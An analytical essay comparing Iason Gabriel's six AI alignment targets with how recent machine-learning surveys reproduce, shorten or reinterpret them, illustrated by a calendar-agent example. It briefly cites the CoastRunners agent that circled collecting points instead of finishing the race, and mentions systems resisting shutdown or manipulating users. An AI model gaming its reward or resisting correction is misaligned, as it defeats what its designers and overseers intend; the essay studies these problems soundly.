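# How machine-learning surveys summarize the philosophical typology of AI alignment targets

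## The six alignment targets and the argument that links them

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Developers build modern systems by choosing a measure of success and letting an automatic procedure adjust the system until it scores well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Alignment research is needed because a system can score well while doing things its makers never wanted. The survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023) describes the aim as AI behaviour in line with human intentions and values. Intentions and values can conflict, because a person may intend something wrong or something disastrous for themselves.

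Better training cannot settle what an AI system should align with. An alignment target is an answer to that question, such as a user's instructions or a society's values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher and political theorist then at DeepMind, distinguishes six targets: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel said in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), that he wanted to show machine-learning researchers that the choice of values deserved their attention.

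Much of that audience probably now meets his list in a survey, a paper that mainly organizes and summarizes existing research. Some surveys copy the list, some shorten it, and some replace it with other goals. The list alone leaves out most of the original, which is argument. He introduces nearly every target to fix a problem with the one before it, and the list does not show what those problems were.

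Gabriel splits the alignment problem into a technical half, how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative half, which values or principles to encode. He doubts what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers can finish the technical half first and add the values later, once people have agreed on some. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act produces the greatest happiness for the greatest number, has the same maximizing structure and so fits this method fairly easily. Rights are harder to fit, because adding up the benefits to other people is not enough to outweigh a right. The choice of training method may therefore narrow the choice of values.

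Surveys of language-model alignment discuss one such method at length, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is commonly modeled as 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Under this formula, an answer that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its answers earn high scores. Ji and colleagues note that raters bring the biases of their cultural backgrounds and occasionally add biases on purpose, and that a single reward model may struggle to represent the values of a diverse society. Under RLHF, the alignment target is by default whatever the raters' choices happen to reflect.

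### From instructions to values

Gabriel starts by observing that "value" often stands in for something else. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 about the purpose we really desire. The Asilomar AI Principles, a statement from a conference of AI researchers, refer to human values. Jan Leike and colleagues asked in 2018 how to build agents that follow the user's intentions. These goals sound alike but differ a good deal. Gabriel examines the differences mainly for the simplest case, one person with one AI agent, and leaves disagreement between people to the next section of his paper.

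An agent that aligns with instructions does "what I instruct it to do", but it may take those instructions too literally. Following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Gabriel cites King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Gabriel also cites an agent that researchers trained to maximize its score in the racing game CoastRunners, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The problem gets worse with scale. Nobody can write down an objective that captures everything people care about, so an agent will pursue some proxy, and even a nearly correct proxy can have a disastrous optimum. Since CoastRunners appears under this heading, "instruction" evidently covers a reward function as well as a spoken command.

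The next target is expressed intentions, where the agent does "what I intend it to do". Such an agent would know without being told not to destroy property while running an errand. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to put great effort into closing the gap between instruction and intention, and that closing it may take a complete model of human language, culture and institutions. But he does not think alignment should stop at intentions. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, he treats an intention as a partial plan whose details a person fills in along the way, and a very fast system will meet situations that the plan does not cover, with nobody at hand to ask. Some intentions also raise moral questions, as when a person tells the agent to do what is best for everyone. Finally, people can form intentions irrationally, on bad information, or in order to hurt someone, and an agent that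 understands such an intention will still carry it out.

He next turns to revealed preferences, where the agent does "what my behaviour reveals I prefer". In the Future of Life Institute interview, he suggests that watching a person's behaviour could help fill the gaps that direct communication leaves. This helps with incomplete intentions but does almost nothing about faulty ones, and he says in the same interview that revealed preferences share many of the weaknesses of intentions. He doesn't resolve the objection about faulty intentions for another two steps.

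Revealed preferences do have attractions. The agent can observe people, work out what they are trying to achieve and cooperate with them. It can react in real time, the data are available, and welfare economists have studied the approach for decades. RLHF is a near relative, with the difference that the choices belong to raters and not to the person who later uses the system. Gabriel's practical objections are that many different reward functions fit any given behaviour, a problem that Andrew Ng and Russell called degeneracy, and that behaviour shows little about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies. His philosophical objection is that a preference has no obvious authority just because someone acts on it, and he backs this with three kinds of case:

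- People prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction, severe impatience or a wish to hurt themselves.
- People have preferences about how others live, including others' sexuality and private behaviour, and some of these preferences are malicious. An agent that counted them all would restrict other people's freedom.
- Preferences adapt. The economist Amartya Sen observed that a person who has known mostly misfortune may make peace with deprivation more easily than someone from a luckier background. An agent that learned from such a person's choices would learn the deprivation too.

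Informed preferences are the natural fix for errors that come from missing information and poor reasoning. The agent does what the person would want from it if they were "rational and informed". Nobody can observe these preferences, so a designer has to apply a corrective filter to the choices people actually make, and the method is no longer purely empirical. Gabriel also takes a deeper objection from David Hume, that full information and good means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal. A person can know every relevant fact, reason without error, and still want to harm themselves or somebody else.

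One could reply that a truly rational person would not choose worthless ends. Kant, Derek Parfit and Sen all hold versions of this view, which implies that a person who gives up health and friendship to count the blades of grass in a field is mistaken about what they have reason to do. Gabriel sets this view aside without refuting it, because philosophers dispute whether rationality applies to ends, and those who think it does disagree about which ends it requires.

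Gabriel therefore proposes interests, or well-being, as a target. An agent with this target does whatever is best for the person, "objectively speaking", including promoting goods such as health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. This answers the objection about faulty intentions, because an agent that served a person's real interests would not help that person to self-harm, and in a group it would be less likely to harm others. Gabriel treats "do not act against human interests" as a rough boundary condition on acceptable AI, alongside safety.

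The step from informed preferences to interests depends on the claim that people disagree deeply about what rationality demands but only narrowly about what makes a life go well. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gabriel calls this a matter of empirical fact. He cites Sen and Martha Nussbaum's work on human capabilities, which he says has gained some acceptance across cultures. This evidence is only suggestive. A defender of informed preferences could answer that people agree about health and shelter only at a level too general to guide an agent in hard cases. Whether the claim holds matters little to Gabriel's final position, since he does not settle on interests either.

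Interests fail as a final target because they leave out entitlement. Stealing may be in a person's interest, but that person has no right to steal. Punishing an innocent scapegoat might avert a riot, but it would still be wrong. An account of interests also needs outside rules for weighing one person's interests against another's and for deciding whose interests count, including whether those of animals or people not yet born do. It may also miss things that matter apart from anyone's interest, such as the natural environment. Gabriel concludes that an agent should do "what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society". He calls this last target values.

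The definition is awkward because "morally ought" sounds like a matter of fact, while "as defined by the individual or society" sounds like a matter of opinion. Gabriel, aware of this, says that philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist, but that developers could only ever align a system with beliefs about value, and that shared moral beliefs are useful to a community whether or not they match any such facts. An example he gives in the Future of Life Institute interview shows the risk of relying on these beliefs. He recalls that in the Moral Machine experiment, an online study that asked very large numbers of people whom a self-driving car should spare, respondents in many parts of the world placed more weight on the lives of the rich than on those of the poor. An agent that simply copied such beliefs would inherit the bias.

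Gabriel calls the fourth target "ideal preferences" in his abstract and "informed preferences or desires" in the body of the paper.

### What Gabriel concludes

The main advantage Gabriel claims for values as an alignment target is that a designer who aligns a system with moral principles no longer has to choose between intentions, revealed preferences and interests. A principle can determine how much each counts and when. John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics rank a robot's duty to obey below the ban on harming humans and above its duty to preserve itself. Both combine a person's direction with constraints the person cannot remove. Principles can also account for justice and rights where a single total of well-being would leave them out, and they can cover animals, future people and the natural world.

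He concludes that AI should not align with instructions, expressed intentions or revealed preferences alone, but he never tells developers to ignore what users ask for. This is a narrower claim than "align AI with human values". One remedy is to build in objective constraints on what an agent may do. A better one is a set of principles that places human direction inside a moral framework that people widely endorse despite their different beliefs.

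That leaves the questions of which principles to use and who chooses them. Gabriel rejects the plan of discovering the true moral theory and programming it in, because he doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth about morality. Even if one did, people would still hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs, as the political philosopher John Rawls argued, and anyone who built the theory into a powerful technology would be imposing it on everyone else. The task is then to find principles that are fair to people who disagree, a problem Gabriel calls "political not metaphysical".

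Gabriel examines three ways of finding such principles and does not choose between them. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people already accept for different reasons. His best candidate is human rights, but the most widely supported rights, which forbid harm, give the least guidance about what to pursue. The second is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, Rawls's thought experiment in which nobody knows their own position or moral beliefs. Gabriel expects them to choose safety and, more tentatively, human control and a guarantee for the worst-off. The third is to combine individual views. Adding up preferences is difficult because individuals can be inconsistent and because of the impossibility theorems that began with Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow. He is more hopeful about voting and public deliberation, partly because they can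 make the result legitimate.

### One request, six targets

Gabriel uses a different example for almost every target, which makes it hard to see how far the targets disagree about any one case. This section therefore uses a single case. Dana has an AI agent that manages her calendar, and she tells it, "Clear my week so I can finish the report." The calendar holds a hospital check-up on Tuesday, a hearing on Wednesday about a junior colleague's complaint, daily calls with a client, and a board meeting on Friday at which Dana will present the report. She is the only witness at the hearing. She knows what the hearing means to her colleague, but she has told the agent that she dreads it and wants to miss it.

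| Target | Board meeting | Check-up | Client calls | Nights | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | deletes | deletes | deletes | leaves alone | deletes |
| Expressed intentions | keeps | keeps | postpones | leaves alone | cancels |
| Revealed preferences | keeps | postpones | keeps | schedules writing | cancels |
| Informed preferences | keeps | keeps | postpones | schedules writing | cancels |
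| Interests | keeps | keeps | postpones | protects sleep | cancels |
| Values (Harm Principle) | keeps | keeps | postpones | asks Dana | keeps |

The literal agent deletes the meeting Dana is writing the report for. The agent that follows her intentions understands that she meant work that takes time away from her writing, and that she meant the hearing too.

Suppose Dana put off three check-ups last year, never missed a client call, and worked through the night before every deadline. An agent that follows revealed preferences ranks the client above the hospital and books her nights for writing. Her record would look the same if she were afraid of hospitals or could not make the clinic's hours. The agent cannot tell which explanation is correct, which is a small example of degeneracy.

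Dana has two unopened messages. Her client has shelved the project, and the hospital wants to follow up an abnormal result. If she knew this, she would drop the calls and go to the check-up, so the agent reverses both decisions. It still books the four nights without sleep, because she knows what they will do to her and wants the report to be brilliant. Better information has changed her means but not her end, as Hume would expect.

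The agent that serves her interests refuses to book the nights and perhaps asks the board for another week. It also cancels the hearing, which would use up her time and goodwill without benefiting her. One could object that loyalty to a colleague is part of a good life, which would make her interests and values more alike. Gabriel's stealing example depends on the two still being different.

Under values, with Mill's principle standing in for whatever a society might endorse, the agent puts the hearing back on Dana's calendar because her colleague has a claim on her testimony. It returns the decision about working nights to Dana because the person she harms is mainly herself. Moving from interests to values therefore gives her less say over the hearing and more over her nights, so the six targets don't form a ladder of increasing control over the user. A different principle would fill in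 the last row differently. An agent modelled on a wise and compassionate person might well plead with her to sleep. The typology doesn't specify which principle to use, and Gabriel leaves that problem to fair procedures.

### Five checks, and the surveys to apply them to

The argument suggests five questions to ask about any summary of the typology.

1. Which targets do the authors name? The bare word "preferences" needs care, since it may cover revealed preferences, informed preferences or both.
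2. How do they define them? In Gabriel's usage interests are objective goods and values concern what an agent morally ought to do. Authors who write "values" for anything people happen to care about have changed the target.
3. How do they relate the targets to one another? His order carries an argument, and his last target can take in several of the earlier ones.
4. Do they report the objections? Without them a reader cannot tell why anyone would move on from intentions, which many technical researchers regard as the goal.
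5. Do they report his conclusion? It has two parts: principles that combine a person's direction with constraints, and a fair way to choose those principles amid disagreement. "AI should align with human values" is not his conclusion. It is close to the formula whose vagueness he set out to clear up.

A paper counts as a major survey for these questions if it meets three conditions. Its subject must be the alignment of AI systems or language models, with some account of what alignment aims at. It must date from 2022 or later, when RLHF moved from research into widely used chatbots. It must also have some influence, which is the hardest condition to judge. Peer-reviewed publication and citations in recent work are some evidence of influence, but a citation doesn't show that anyone reads the survey's pages on alignment targets.

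Ji and colleagues easily qualify. Their survey covers the whole field, they have kept revising it, and *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, an experimental paper from February 2026, still cites it. *On the Essence and Prospect* (2024) appeared in the survey track of IJCAI, a large AI conference. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, an October 2026 paper on cultural values, cites both it and the 2023 survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human*. Shen and colleagues' *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) is 76 pages long and focuses on language models.

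Two more papers are included mainly for their subject. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) devote their survey, *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, to alignment goals because they believe researchers had not fully discussed what to align with. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) is a position paper by title but contains a systematic literature review and a section on the goals of alignment.

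Two other surveys are borderline cases. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) covers alignment as one safety topic among several, though it does raise the question of whether a model should align with its users, its developers or society. Chang and colleagues revised *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) as recently as January 2026, and it belongs with the rest by date and subject. However, its subtitle runs from instruction understanding to intention reasoning to reliable generation, so it includes only the first two of Gabriel's six targets.

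## Reproducing the typology as a table

The fullest copy of the typology in these surveys is a table with six rows. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed 411 papers on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning, most of them from the five years to January 2024. They call alignment bidirectional because developers adapt AI systems to people while people also adapt to AI systems, by learning to understand, criticize and work with them. The preprint dates from June 2024, and *Position* is a 2025 version of the same paper. (Hua Shen, the first author, is not the Shen who led the 2023 survey of language-model alignment.)

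The authors complain that researchers use words like "intentions", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably without explaining the differences. In response, they provide a table that defines each goal and lists its limitations and risks. The introduction recommends this table to practitioners, so many readers will probably see it without having Gabriel's article at hand.

### Row by row

The table does very well on the first two checks, which targets the authors name and how they define them. It has all six targets in the original order, and the first five definitions match Gabriel's word for word. The limitations follow his text almost as closely. Those for instructions and intentions are complete sentences of his, 38 and 25 words long, and for informed preferences the authors mainly change the pronouns. About three quarters of the words in the two columns are his. The table keeps his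 British spellings, "behaviour" and "optimise", in a paper that otherwise uses American ones. It also keeps "the principal", his term for the person who directs the agent, without explaining it. The table has no quotation marks, though its caption cites him alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

With so much copied text, most of the damage comes from omission. Each row has room for one or a few objections.

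| Target | Objections in the table | Objections missing from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A written objective is only a proxy for what people care about | Agents can obey too literally; a nearly correct proxy can have a disastrous optimum |
| Expressed intentions | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful | Plans have gaps that a fast agent must fill alone; some intentions raise moral questions |
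| Revealed preferences | People prefer things that harm them, have preferences about others' conduct, and adapt | Many reward functions fit the same behaviour; behaviour shows little about rare situations |
| Informed preferences | Designers must filter what they observe, so the method is not strictly empirical | Good information and reasoning are compatible with harmful goals |
| Interests | An interest is not an entitlement; trade-offs between people are hard | Whose interests count; things that matter apart from anyone's interest |
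| Values | Someone must specify the values, and someone must choose who does so | None of the main difficulties |

The table's worst omission is in the row on informed preferences. It leaves out Hume's objection, which is Gabriel's reason for looking beyond informed preferences, and keeps only the complaint that the method is no longer strictly empirical. That is a weak reason to reject the target, because it applies to the next two targets as well. Nobody can directly observe what is objectively good for a person, and Gabriel calls the interests approach only "quasi-empiricist". If anything, the complaint supports returning to revealed preferences rather than moving on to interests.

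The row on revealed preferences omits degeneracy, the objection that machine-learning readers could most easily use. It keeps the philosophical objections but makes them too brief to follow easily. It includes the point that people have preferences about the conduct of others, but not the reason this is a problem, which is that an agent serving those preferences may restrict other people's freedom. The phrase "due to adaptiveness" is worse, because engineers usually want a system to be adaptive. Few readers will guess that it refers to people who have learned to expect little from life.

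This objection should have been especially useful in a paper about how people and AI systems change one another. If people adapt to an AI system and the system then learns from their choices, it is partly learning from its own influence. Shen and colleagues discuss how AI changes people's values, but they draw on earlier research about social agents, not on adaptive preferences.

The table also renames the fourth target, which Gabriel calls "informed preferences or desires". Its main label is "Desires", with "Informed Preferences" in brackets. Without "informed", a desire is whatever a person happens to want, which is what the rationality condition was supposed to correct. Neither desires nor interests appear in the sentence that introduces the goals, which cites research on intentions, preferences, instructions and values. This fits poorly with the caption, which describes all six goals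 as "prevailing". Gabriel presents them only as goals designers could choose.

The third check is how a summary relates the targets to one another. Shen and colleagues say they summarize the relationships between the goals, but their table has no column for them. Only the order of the rows reflects the argument, in which most targets address a problem with an earlier one. A column headed "problem it solves" would have preserved most of this argument and shown that a step is missing between informed preferences and interests.

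### What people ought to do

In the text around the table, Shen and colleagues report that Gabriel argues for values as the best possible goal "at the current stage". He prefers values to the other five targets, but his argument doesn't depend on the stage of AI development. Shen and colleagues leave out his main reason, that moral principles can combine the other targets, and the other advantages he claims for principles. They say the table summarizes the rationale for choosing values, but it only lists faults in the other five and notes that values are currently the best possibility.

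Values are therefore the only option left, and a reader could easily conclude that a well-aligned agent should disregard instructions and intentions. But Gabriel says that designers may want to leave "significant scope for direction through expressed intention". The review omits this half of his conclusion, which would matter most to someone building an assistant, so it only partly passes the fifth check, whether a summary reports his conclusion.

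The paper then quotes Russell, who wrote in 2014 that an autonomous system should align its values with those of the people around it, so that its actions contribute to "the maximization of value for the humans". Here value is a quantity for the system to increase. Gabriel recommends moral principles partly because they tend to replace simple maximization with something more discriminating, so the paper supports one choice with two different ideas of value.

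They then define their own goal as aligned AI systems that "do what people morally ought to do", as individuals or society define it, whereas Gabriel's agent does what *it* morally ought to do. The change may be a slip, and nothing later in the review seems to depend on it, but a person and their agent can have different duties. In the calendar example from the previous section, Dana ought to testify at her colleague's hearing. Her agent ought to keep the hearing on her calendar and perhaps remind her why it matters, but it ought not to send a statement in her name.

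People also have special duties to their own children and friends, which a system that serves thousands of strangers doesn't share. Such a system may owe its users an impartiality that people don't expect from a friend. Gabriel's definition requires a designer to ask what is right for an artificial agent in its particular position, while the review's definition only requires asking what is right for a human being.

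The survey keeps more of the other half of his conclusion, on how to choose principles when people disagree. It lists the parties AI might align with, including users, developers, companies and governments, and accepts that these groups hold conflicting values. It also rejects the search for a single true moral theory. Of his three ways to find fair principles, it takes up the combination of individual views.

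Shen and colleagues change the meaning of Gabriel's word "compatible". Gabriel wants a method of selecting principles that is "compatible with the fact that we live in a diverse world", so the method has to be compatible with disagreement. Shen and colleagues recommend selecting "the appropriate principles for compatible human groups", which requires people to be compatible with one another. Gabriel's problem is how to be fair to people who disagree and must live with the same technology. Sorting them into groups that already agree would avoid this problem, if it were possible.

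### From moral values to psychological values

A table near the start of a review can still shape much of the review if reviewers use it to classify the literature. Shen and colleagues began with 34,213 records, kept the 2,136 whose titles or abstracts contained one of their keywords, and then selected 411 that could help answer one of six research questions. Two people coded each paper, and their labels agreed 78% of the time, not corrected for chance agreement.

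The six questions concern which "essential human values" researchers have aligned models with, how researchers measure those values and build them into systems, how people evaluate the results, how designers support collaboration, and how developers adapt AI to different groups. None is about alignment targets in Gabriel's sense. The keyword list in *Position* includes "value" and "principle" but not "instruction", "intention", "preference" or "interest". These omissions probably excluded few papers, since "user" and "alignment" were also keywords.

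One 2024 draft of the review says that it covers all the goals, and that the reviewers identified the value in each paper because many studies emphasize value alignment. The resulting codes record which value a paper addresses, but not whether the aim was for a model to follow instructions, satisfy preferences or serve people's interests. The review therefore doesn't show how research effort divides among the six targets, although its 411 coded papers would have been a good basis for finding out.

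Shen and colleagues base their list of values on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Theory of Basic Values. The theory sorts what people care about into types such as self-direction, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition and benevolence, and groups these types into four broader families. Shen and colleagues prefer it to other theories because it applies across cultures, fits both individuals and groups, and is already common in natural language processing research. They matched the values they found in the papers to Schwartz's types and added two of their own for AI tools, usability and human-likeness, for a total of twelve types.

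At this point "values" changes its meaning. For Schwartz, a value is a belief about desirable states or conduct that holds across situations and guides how a person chooses and judges. Whether someone has a value is a psychological fact about them. For Gabriel, values concern what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. A questionnaire can establish that a man values power over others, but whether an AI system should help him get it is a moral question.

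Gabriel mentions a case where the psychological sense is useful. Researchers used "social value orientation", roughly a measure of how much weight people give to others' outcomes, to help autonomous vehicles predict what other drivers would do. The measure can help a vehicle identify a selfish driver who is unlikely to give way, but not decide how it ought to treat that driver.

The review's table of human values illustrates the gap between the two senses. It marks the values that no paper in the review's collection examined. The review describes loyalty and environmental protection as crucial for alignment and often overlooked, but the table's caption warns that people might not want AI to encode every value listed, such as social power, because of possible harm. Both judgments seem right by common sense, yet neither comes from Schwartz's theory, which counts loyalty and social power equally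 as values. Deciding which gaps researchers should fill requires a moral standard, which the sixth target was supposed to supply.

A list of values also gives no guidance when two of them conflict. In Dana's week, finishing the report falls under achievement, the hospital check-up under security (which includes health) and the hearing under benevolence (which includes loyalty). Mill's Harm Principle at least settles what to do about the hearing.

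Many of the interests Gabriel describes also appear in the list: health under security, education under achievement, friendship under benevolence and self-respect under self-direction. Gabriel considers these things good for a person whether or not the person cares about them, whereas a psychologist lists them because people do care about them. Someone who has adapted to deprivation may place little value on education, and an agent guided by that person's values would go wrong in the same way as one guided by their preferences. The authors list adaptation as an objection to preferences, but it applies equally to the values they adopt.

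The review's psychological list is a reasonable place to start, but it can't be the target. Gabriel concedes that developers can only align AI with beliefs about value, and psychologists are the people to ask about beliefs. He also draws on social psychology. But he means moral beliefs, while the review's list also includes pleasure, wealth and an exciting life. He also argues that nobody can work out what ought to happen just by studying what people do or believe, since people can be mistaken. Someone still has to decide whose beliefs to count, and whether to include those of sociopaths.

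The coding uses "value" even more broadly. The types for AI tools cover convenience, customization and transparency, which are qualities people want in a product. Shen and colleagues also file a model's general capability under achievement, and say that most of the research covers it. In Schwartz's theory, achievement is the personal success people want, judged by their society's standards, whereas accuracy is a property of the model. If accuracy counts as a human value, almost any paper that improves performance is about value alignment.

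The survey's table of goals separates preferences from values, but its coding scheme counts preferences, too, as values. The scheme classifies values by source, with work on matching particular people's preferences under individual sources and work on general human preferences under social sources.

### The 2025 version

*Position* appeared in the Position Paper Track of NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. It mainly calls on researchers to define explicitly what they mean by "alignment". The September 2025 text puts the table of six goals in an appendix, although the typology seems well suited to that task. The caption still describes the goals as prevailing and human values as the main one.

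In the main text, under the heading "Align with What", *Position* notes that researchers often define human values vaguely or inconsistently, and it responds with Schwartz's theory. The 2024 drafts first discussed what the goal of alignment was, and discussed which values to use only after choosing values as the goal. The new order presents Schwartz's psychological list as the direct answer to the question that Gabriel's six targets were meant to open up.

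Some of Gabriel's targets do appear in the main text, as sources of evidence. The authors distinguish explicit feedback, such as ratings and statements in ordinary language, from implicit feedback, such as the options a person discards. Both are ways for people to "specify" their values. On this view, an instruction or a revealed preference is evidence of what a person values, whereas Gabriel treats each as a possible target and wants principles to decide how much authority it has.

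The difference would matter to Dana, because Mill's principle left the decision about working nights to her. If her instructions are only evidence about her values, an agent with better evidence has no reason to defer to her.

*Position* also extends the earlier phrase about compatibility, citing Gabriel in support of selecting values "compatible with specific societies or situations". Gabriel does leave open whether the relevant beliefs are those of one person, one society or the whole world. But people within a society also disagree, so choosing values society by society only makes his problem smaller. The authors partly recognize this, since they go on to propose democratic methods for turning individual values into collective agreements.

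Their technical proposals return to preferences. To convert people's varied values into a form that can train a reward model, they suggest the Bradley-Terry model, which the previous section gave as the formula for RLHF, or the Elo rating system, which chess organizations use to rank players. Both methods usually start from pairwise comparisons, which here are people's choices. The authors also suggest that future systems might learn from sensor recordings of human behaviour. A system trained in these ways would be learning from preferences, whatever its designers called the target, and it would face degeneracy, the objection that the table of goals left out.

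## Shortening the typology to a list

Few surveys give the typology six table rows. Ji and colleagues summarize it in one 31-word sentence, in the part of their survey that sets out the objectives of alignment. They first ask how people can build AI systems that behave in line with human intentions and values, and they concede that researchers have no agreed definition of alignment. They then quote two earlier versions of the question, one from Leike and colleagues about user intentions and one from OpenAI in 2023 about how to make systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Because both mention intentions, Ji and colleagues conclude that a clear goal for alignment requires an accurate account of human intentions. They add that "human" might refer to one person or to humanity as a whole.

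They then write that Gabriel "breaks down intentions into several categories" and name three (instruction, expressed intentions and revealed preferences), followed by "and so on". Their next paragraph introduces four principles of their own.

Ji and colleagues mistakenly leave out informed preferences, interests and values. They also mistakenly treat intentions, one of Gabriel's six targets, as the class that contains all six.

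### Where the list stops

An author can write "and so on" when readers can continue the series themselves, but they can't do that here. Instructions, intentions and revealed preferences are what Dana says, means and does. Readers would probably guess that the next item is another clue to what she wants, such as her ratings of the agent's past work. Gabriel's next items are instead what Dana would want with better information, what is good for her, and what the agent ought to do. Watching Dana isn't enough to determine any of these, because someone also has to judge what counts as sound reasoning, a good life or a right action.

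Gabriel concludes that AI should not align with instructions, expressed intentions or revealed preferences alone, but these are the only three targets that Ji and colleagues name. Someone who knows his article only through their survey will not know what he proposes instead.

Ji and colleagues fairly describe instructions as following "my direct orders" and revealed preferences as preferences based on behaviour. They describe expressed intentions as acting on "my underlying wishes", which isn't quite right, because an expressed intention is what a person means by an instruction. Dana means for the agent to cancel the hearing, but her underlying wish may be to be the sort of colleague who would testify. An agent that acted on that wish would overrule her expressed intention, and it would need something like the corrective filter that Gabriel associates with informed preferences to find the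 wish.

### Intentions as the general class

Gabriel moves from instructions to intentions because a person's instructions can differ from what they intend, as King Midas's did. The move makes no sense if an instruction is already a kind of intention.

Intentions also differ from preferences in that they settle what a person will do, at least for the time being. On Bratman's account, this is because an intention is a partial plan. A smoker can prefer cigarettes to chewing gum all day and still intend to quit, so an agent that helps him needs to know whether to serve his preference or his intention.

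Values fit the label worst. When Dana's agent restores the hearing under Mill's principle, it acts against her intentions, and sorting those intentions into finer categories would never produce that result.

Calling the targets categories of intentions misleads readers more than leaving some of them out. If Ji and colleagues had named all six targets but kept that label, readers would wrongly conclude that moral duty is a kind of human intention. If they had named only three but called them some of the possible targets of alignment, readers would have an incomplete but accurate picture. Readers can also tell from the words "and so on" that something is missing and look it up, but they have no similar sign that the label is wrong.

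Calling every option a kind of intention also sidesteps Gabriel's objection that intentions can be faulty. He wants AI aligned with something besides intentions, but under this label a developer only has to choose the right kind of intention.

A more charitable reading is that Ji and colleagues use "intentions" loosely, for whatever people want from an AI system. Many technical researchers do this, and elsewhere in the survey Ji and colleagues define feedback as information that aligns a system with "human intent". But Gabriel's article starts from this loose usage, and one of his examples of it is the question from Leike and colleagues that introduces the list in the survey. The loose reading also does not fit well with the survey's phrase "human intentions and values", which implies that values are something other than intentions.

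### One hidden objective

The technical chapters of the survey suggest why the label may have seemed natural. Ji and colleagues sort the feedback people give AI systems into labels, rewards, demonstrations and comparisons. They add that all four can count as attempts to convey one hidden reward function, which a system could estimate from any of them by Bayesian inference. If a person has a single hidden objective, her orders, plans and choices are clues to it, and it hardly matters which word names them all. In the 2025 version of their paper, Shen and colleagues likewise treat instructions and choices as evidence.

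Ji and colleagues acknowledge that clues such as a rater's choices can mislead. They borrow an example in which action A always yields 1, while action B yields 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. A rater who compares single results will choose A 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices with the RLHF formula will score A about 0.4 points above B, even though B yields 4 on average. This happens even if the rater judges every comparison correctly, because the comparisons don't record how much better one result is than another.

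That is a measurement problem, and richer feedback could solve it. Gabriel's philosophical objections are about whether preferences should have authority over what a system does. Even if a system measured exactly how much an addict wants a drug, that would not settle whether it should supply the drug.

The same gap appears in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Ji and colleagues explain in some mathematical detail. A person and a robot play a game with a shared reward function r, which depends on parameters θ that the robot cannot see. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it by watching the person and asking questions. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to defer to her, and it gains nothing by manipulating her, since that would only make what it learns from her less reliable. Ji and colleagues describe the robot as pursuing the human's true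 goal.

The mathematics is the same whether the true goal θ encodes what Dana wants, what she would want if she opened her two messages, or what is good for her. But the robot books four nights of writing if θ encodes her wants and refuses if it encodes her interests. The robot learns only from Dana's behaviour, so in practice it will tend towards her revealed preferences unless designers build in a theory of how her behaviour departs from what is good for her. If the survey listed all six targets, readers would at least know to ask what θ is.

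### From intentions to RICE

The four principles that follow Gabriel's name are robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). A robust system keeps to the correct objective in unfamiliar situations and under deliberate attack. An interpretable system has inner reasoning that people can understand. People can direct and correct a controllable system, which doesn't resist shutdown or a change of goals. An ethical system upholds human norms and values, which Ji and colleagues take to include social conventions as well as moral rules.

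The principles are useful for organizing a survey, and Ji and colleagues use them to classify the whole field in a table that records which principles each line of research mainly serves. But Gabriel asks what a system should conform to, while RICE lists properties of a system that conforms. Ji and colleagues partly acknowledge this difference when they call the four principles intermediate objectives rather than end goals. Their end goal remains alignment with human intentions and values, which they tried to clarify with the sentence about Gabriel. They then use the word "Concretely" to move from that incomplete list of ends to a complete list of means.

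Robustness and interpretability are compatible with all six targets, since a system could carry out literal orders reliably and explain itself. Controllability comes closest to instructions and intentions, and ethicality comes closest to values. Informed preferences and interests have no counterpart, except perhaps where ethicality rules out harm to individuals.

A RICE agent for Dana would behave as well in an odd week as in a normal one, and would let her follow its reasoning and reverse its decisions. It would probably keep the hearing, because most people think a sole witness should turn up. It is unclear whether the agent should book the four nights. It is also unclear why it should keep the check-up: because she meant to, because she would want to if she had read the hospital's message, or because it is good for her.

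Ji and colleagues also list the principles in no particular order, whereas Gabriel wants principles that determine how much each consideration counts and when. Both cite Asimov's laws of robotics, which Gabriel finds useful because they are ranked. Ji and colleagues leave out the ranking and take from the laws that robots should benefit humans and that this is hard to achieve. They do rank two of their principles in practice, since they say an aligned language model ought to refuse harmful requests, which puts ethicality above a user's orders, but they never turn this into a general rule. They also write from the standpoint of the people who govern and design AI systems, and for them controllability is mostly about oversight and correction. They give little attention to someone like Dana, who only wants her week cleared.

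In the table, RLHF mainly serves two principles, controllability and ethicality. Readers who know Gabriel's list would want an argument for ethicality, because RLHF learns from raters' choices, and he denies that choices carry moral authority by themselves. Ji and colleagues name feedback on ethical questions as an open challenge. They also worry about feedback data that underrepresents some demographic groups, but this second concern is about whose preferences the system learns.

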